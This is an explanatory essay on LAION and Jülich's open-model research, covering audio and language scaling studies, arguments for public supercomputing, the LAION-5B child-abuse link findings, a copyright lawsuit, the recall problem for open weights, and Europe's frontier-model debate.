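The CLAP2 models have 27 million to 340 million weights, and the team trained each at 11 different lengths, up to about a billion samples. They used the 2025 study's formula to fit the average error on MAEB-30, a set of 30 audio tasks. At the largest budget, doubling the computation raises the score by about 1.8 points. A curve fitted only to runs below 10<sup>11</sup> GFLOPs accurately predicted the results of the best larger runs.

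This study mainly aimed to decide how to allocate a compute budget, not to choose between designs. The fits suggest that the number of samples should grow about 1.4 times as fast as model size, but the evidence is weak because at most budgets the best run was at the edge of the range tested. The direct comparisons are more useful. Training on clips of up to 30 seconds gave a score 4.1 points higher than training on clips of up to two minutes, and used 3.5 times less computation.

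The largest model, CLAP2-L, scores 53.6% on MAEB-30, against 35.2% for an earlier LAION model and 53.5% for a model more than 20 times its size. Nearly all of the gain over the earlier LAION model is in speech, which makes up 18 of the 30 tasks:

| Type of task | Earlier LAION-CLAP | CLAP2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 26.4% | 54.6% |
| Music | 68.4% | 76.2% |
| Other sounds | 28.3% | 27.9% |

These models also differ in data, design and computation, which is the problem the 2025 study was meant to solve. CLAP2-L is strong for its size, but the scores don't show how much of that is due to the new dataset.

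Wijngaard and colleagues acknowledge computing time on both JUWELS Booster and JUPITER but don't say which runs used which machine. JUPITER is JSC's newer and larger supercomputer. Each node has four NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining a processor with a GPU that has 95 GB of fast memory. The group got some of its JUPITER time through the Gauss Centre's competition for AI projects.

LAION's *CLAP HTSAT Multi-Node Scaling Benchmark* measured how well audio training scales across JUPITER's nodes. On 512 GPUs, the smaller of two models kept 87.3% of the per-GPU speed it had on a single four-GPU node, and the larger kept 84.5%. The smaller model processed about 279,000 clips a second, or about a billion an hour.

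Real training would probably be slower. The test used random artificial sound, so the machine didn't have to load any recordings, and the models had an older design than CLAP2. The efficiency figure only compares JUPITER with itself, and even on one node the GPUs reached just 21% of their theoretical peak speed.

### Language models in a wider consortium

OpenEuroLLM is a European consortium developing open language models with support from the European Commission. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) studied how to set up its training runs. Jitsev is the only one of the seven authors from JSC, and one other lists LAION. The team trained the models on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with AMD GPUs, so the computing and most of the work came from outside Jülich. They used model designs similar to those in earlier work by Jitsev's group, and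 chose their training text partly because it had done well in the group's 2025 comparison of language datasets.

The study measured how the best learning rate and batch size change with scale. It didn't compare rival designs, but a fair comparison depends on good settings for each candidate. The team trained models with 47 million to 1.7 billion weights on up to 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The best batch size grew mainly with the amount of data, and the best learning rate fell as models got larger. For the 1.7-billion-weight model, which the team had left out when fitting these trends, the predictions missed the best tested learning rate by 37% on average and the best batch size by 22%.

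They had more success predicting the loss, once they chose the right formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + (*AN*<sup>−*α*</sup> + *BD*<sup>−*β*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens. Setting *k* to 1 gives the widely used Chinchilla law, in which model size and data reduce the loss independently. In the best fit, *k* was about 0.41, and the typical error on the held-out model was about a third of the Chinchilla law's.

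Ajroldi and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate at the end of training helps some runs more than others, depending on model size, data and settings. The best learning rate after this final phase was up to four times the best rate before it. The constant-rate shortcut in the CLIP and MaMMUT study leaves this phase out, so it could rank two designs in the wrong order. CLIP and MaMMUT kept their order, but anyone using the shortcut for other designs would need to check some finished runs. Ajroldi and colleagues also caution that their predictions held over roughly a tenfold increase in scale and may fail well beyond that.

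## Does the record justify public computing time for open models?

The OpenCLIP study and the later comparison of CLIP with MaMMUT together took about 3.3 million GPU-hours, most of them on public machines. LAION asked governments for far more than that in a petition and an open letter in 2023. Jitsev made a broader case in 2026.

### The petition and the letter of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a pause in developing large AI models, LAION published a counter-proposal. According to openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), it wanted the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia to build a publicly funded computer with at least 100,000 AI accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), compared with 3,744 in JUWELS Booster. LAION likened the facility to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Researchers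 would use it to train open models as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and outsiders could study the training data too.

The plan was for several groups to run large experiments side by side, not to reserve all those chips for one enormous model, according to an interview in heise online's *Top researchers on the AI Act*. The groups would apply for time as they would at an ordinary computing centre, and large joint projects would get priority.

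LAION opposed a pause because it expected companies or states to carry on in secret while public researchers lost the chance to examine advanced systems. It proposed safety laboratories for the riskiest work, with graded security levels like those in biology. The petition gathered 3,627 signatures. openPetition lists it as failed and never handed in, although the same page shows a submission date of 1 June 2023.

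A month later, LAION repeated the request for public supercomputers in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, which was mainly about the draft AI Act. LAION feared that the law would treat every foundation model as high-risk and make open development impractical. It argued that outsiders can audit open systems, small companies can build on them, and organisations can run them without sending private data to a supplier. It asked for rules that open projects could reasonably meet, requirements proportionate to a model's risk, and large public computing facilities. Jitsev signed as a lab leader at JSC. Other supporters included the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies.

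### The four reasons of Cyron and Jitsev

By 2026, anyone could download capable models from China and the United States, so the advocates had to explain why Europe should still train its own. Cyron and Jitsev, in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own*, accept that using these open-weight models is legitimate and important. Christian Cyron directs an institute for materials modelling at Hereon, another Helmholtz centre. He and Jitsev give four reasons for building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, in Europe:

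1. **Access.** Publishers decide afresh with each release whether to share the weights, and governments can stop them. Nobody has shown that users can adapt an older open model to match the next generation.
2. **Risk.** A model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and methods, which are very hard to work out from the weights. Cyron and Jitsev think that only people who have built some frontier models can assess them properly.
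3. **Opportunity.** Developers see new uses first and can keep a model to themselves for as long as they like.
4. **Understanding the future.** Building these models is itself basic research. It needs an open process from data to finished model, because outside experts cannot fully see what the companies do.

Jitsev has a stake in this question, because more public computing for open models would directly help his field. His Helmholtz profile lists scaling laws and the use of supercomputers for large-scale training among his research topics. Hahn reported in *Open-source AI* that Jitsev had applied, with researchers from Washington and Montreal, for time on JUWELS and on Summit, a US government supercomputer.

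Recent events support the argument about access. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a release. The government lifted the controls within weeks. These were closed models, though, and a government can't switch off weights that users have already downloaded. The danger for users of open weights is that their models would keep working but gradually fall behind.

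On risk, the collaboration's work supports half of the claim. Cherti and colleagues could not establish why OpenAI's CLIP improved faster on ImageNet, because they had its weights but not its data. Later experiments with open datasets showed how strongly filtering and captions affect the results. But researchers can find some problems without access to the training data. cep's *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models* cites an analysis that found more Chinese propaganda in answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, than in answers from ChatGPT, whose training data are secret. The CLIP experiments also did not require a frontier model, since models with a few hundred million weights were enough to show the effect of the data.

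The record does little to support the argument about opportunity. OpenCLIP reproduced a model that OpenAI had announced more than a year earlier, and needed more computing to do it. This was good work and valuable to people who wanted an open version, but it followed OpenAI's lead. The fourth reason has more support, since the scaling studies are basic research that outsiders can repeat and that the companies had not published in this form.

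### Who used the models

According to Helmholtz, users have downloaded models from Jitsev's team at LAION more than 100 million times, and well-known image generators build on them. That is strong evidence of demand, though the number of users may be much smaller, since one program can download the same file many times. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the public computer, because the count probably includes H/14 and G/14, which were trained on Stability AI's GPUs.

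The image generators also relied on different parts of LAION's work. As Hahn reported, the first version of Stable Diffusion used LAION's data with OpenAI's CLIP, so it did not use OpenCLIP.

Cherti and colleagues said in the OpenCLIP paper that their models were not meant for end products, but companies built products on LAION's work anyway. The warning makes more sense as a caution about models that nobody had tested for a particular product than as an objection to commercial use, and it had little practical effect once the files were public. LAION's petition openly promised that public models would benefit small and medium-sized companies, and universities could use the same files for free. Stability AI also supplied computing time for part of the work. These facts weaken the objection that taxpayers subsidised the companies.

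A harder objection is that JUWELS Booster could have run climate models or other simulations in those hours. AI proposals did have to compete with other sciences for their time, and reviewers accepted them. That is some assurance, but the reviewers judged plans rather than results, and no published study appears to compare what the different fields later produced with their GPU-hours.

### The links to child abuse images

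In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Its *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* puts the number of known images in the hundreds. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* gives the full count as 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. About one in every 1.8 million links in the dataset was suspect.

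Gizmodo reported that the researchers searched with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool for identifying prohibited images. According to Fortune (2023), they worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other groups and passed the original links to law enforcement. LAION received an advance copy of the report and withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M the day before publication. It told 404 Media that it was acting out of "an abundance of caution".

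LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), LAION had removed thousands of links. For the eight months before the release, nobody could get the original data from LAION to repeat the OpenCLIP study, which weakened one of the main arguments for funding that study.

Openness did harm here, because everyone who downloaded the original list received the links, and LAION cannot delete those copies. But it also made the discovery possible. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, began his investigation after another researcher noticed suspicious keywords in a public dataset and tipped him off, according to a second report by Fortune (2023). OpenAI's data is private, so no outsider could have noticed such keywords there or knows whether a similar search would find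 anything.

LAION could have avoided much of the harm, and still kept the data open, by having the images checked against databases of known abuse material before it published anything. It seemed to Thiel that enthusiasts with little experience of such safeguards had built the dataset. LAION's volunteers built it outside JSC, but it was then used to train models on JUWELS Booster. A public centre could reasonably make such a check a condition of computing time.

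### The photographer's lawsuit

LAION's programs had to download copies of the pictures to score them. In April 2023 the German photographer Robert Kneschke, who wanted his images out of the training data, sued LAION in Hamburg. The Regional Court dismissed the case in September 2024, finding that the copying fell under an exception in German copyright law for text and data mining for scientific research. Hamburg's Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025.

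These rulings help the Jülich work because they protect creating a free research dataset. They don't settle whether someone may train a model on the pictures, which is what the supercomputer was used for. Some European researchers evidently consider that question open. In L3S's *Open Letter to the European Commission Calls for Legal Clarity*, the signatories ask the Commission to recognise the EU's text and data mining exceptions as a sufficient basis for training on any data developers can lawfully access. They also want research institutions, small companies and open-source projects to have equal access to model development.

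### Weights that nobody can recall

LAION argues that open models are safer because many independent researchers will find faults faster than one company will. The main objection is that a developer cannot take back a released model if a danger is found. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* adds that users can easily remove a model's safeguards, and that thousands of such altered versions already circulate.

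The danger from CLIP models is modest because they only match pictures with text, but it grows when other developers build on them. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety group Thorn had earlier found that open image generators let people create realistic material that facilitates child exploitation.

A public computing centre does not have to publish every model trained on its machines. GovAI's *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* proposed that the National AI Research Resource, a US scheme for public computing, let researchers query powerful models through an interface. Researchers could then look for biases and security flaws without getting a copy of the weights that they or others could misuse.

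LAION argued in its petition that such interfaces are not enough, because they don't let researchers see what a model learned from its data. Access also depends on whoever runs the interface. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) examined six companies' voluntary schemes and found them often insufficient. The companies could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less. A public operator would have less reason to do this, though it would still decide who gets access.

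The better arrangement depends on the research. An interface is enough to test a model for bias, but the scaling studies at Jülich needed full control of the data and training. Even for those studies, approved researchers could work with the weights and data inside a secure centre, much as LAION proposed for dangerous systems. In its letter to Parliament, LAION wanted "broad scientific consensus" to identify the highest-risk models, but that consensus may well not exist when someone has to decide whether to release a model. Publishing OpenCLIP's weights seems easy to defend, but a much more capable general model would need a separate argument.

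### Should Europe build frontier models at all?

In October 2026 European technology companies argued publicly about whether Europe should compete in frontier AI. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, published an essay called "Build or surrender" on 15 October. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports his argument that whoever owns a model can raise its price, restrict its use or withdraw it, and that open weights only partly solve this. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," Mensch wrote. Jarek Kutylowski, head of the translation company DeepL, took a similar view.

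Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks a competitive European frontier lab is unrealistic and sees Europe's chance in applications that run on purchased models. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reportedly leans toward the same view. Cornelißen pointed out that both camps have business interests. Mistral sells models, and companies like Legora depend on buying them.

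Some academics were also cautious. On 19 October the German government announced a partnership with Nvidia to bring more AI chips to Germany. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) called the partnership sensible but no substitute for European control of hardware and software. They thought Europe had the best chance of catching up in specific applications. One of the five researchers, Holger Hoos, had signed LAION's letter to Parliament in 2023.

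Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* calls building a European frontier model a costly mistake. Chip makers, or the companies that put AI to use, may take most of the profit. Europe also pays two to three times as much for energy as the United States, and its planning rules make it hard to build. The think tank cep considers existing European open models good enough for most industrial uses and notes that small models tuned for a specialised task often beat general frontier models.

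If cep is right, most companies have little need for a European frontier model today. But its argument relies on someone in Europe continuing to publish good models. Mistral announced Large 4 as an open-weight model on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month. When Cornelißen wrote on 26 October, Mistral had published neither the weights nor a licence. A short delay proves little, but it illustrates how much users depend on the publisher's decisions, even when the publisher is European.

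*Against Comparative Advantage* proposes that countries such as Germany and Japan put access to American frontier models first, but also train their own models as a fallback that no foreign government can switch off. Such a fallback is a more realistic goal for public computers than matching the best companies' models, and it still addresses much of Cyron and Jitsev's worry about access.

People who accept that Europe needs its own models may still disagree about who should train them. SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, agreed in *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) that Europe risks growing more dependent unless it trains its own models, but it described frontier labs as commercial companies. Public bodies are also backing open projects besides OpenEuroLLM. Ermisch reported in *AI made in Germany* (2026) that a German consortium has published a language model called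 Soofi S with its training data, methods and weights. The European Commission has chosen a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model that covers all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion weights, compared with 2.5 billion in the largest OpenCLIP model.

### How far OpenCLIP was from the frontier

The gap in computation is also large. The scaling law's figure for H/14, about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> multiply-and-add steps, covers only running the model on its training pairs. Each step counts as two operations, and training takes roughly three times as much work as running the model, so training H/14 took about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Developers of current frontier models rarely publish comparable figures, but in 2023 Hahn cited leaked plans by Anthropic for a model using on the order of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 250 times as many as H/14. The best models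 of 2026 have probably used far more.

JUPITER narrows the gap for public computing. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and can perform at least 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Merz inaugurates supercomputer, says Europe can catch up in AI race* (2025). At that speed, 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take the whole machine 116 days. AI training uses less precise numbers, which the chips process much faster, though real runs stay well below the theoretical maximum speed. JUPITER could therefore probably train a model on the scale of those 2023 plans, but other sciences would lose access to the machine for weeks or months. A model a hundred times larger would occupy it for years.

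A facility on the scale LAION wanted would cost far more than the OpenCLIP study. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, estimated that a "CERN for AI" would cost about €100 billion over six years (cited in CEPS, 2024). At an assumed dollar per GPU-hour, all 29 runs in the OpenCLIP study cost about $1 million. Their results are a good reason to fund more projects of that size, but weak evidence for spending a hundred thousand times as much.
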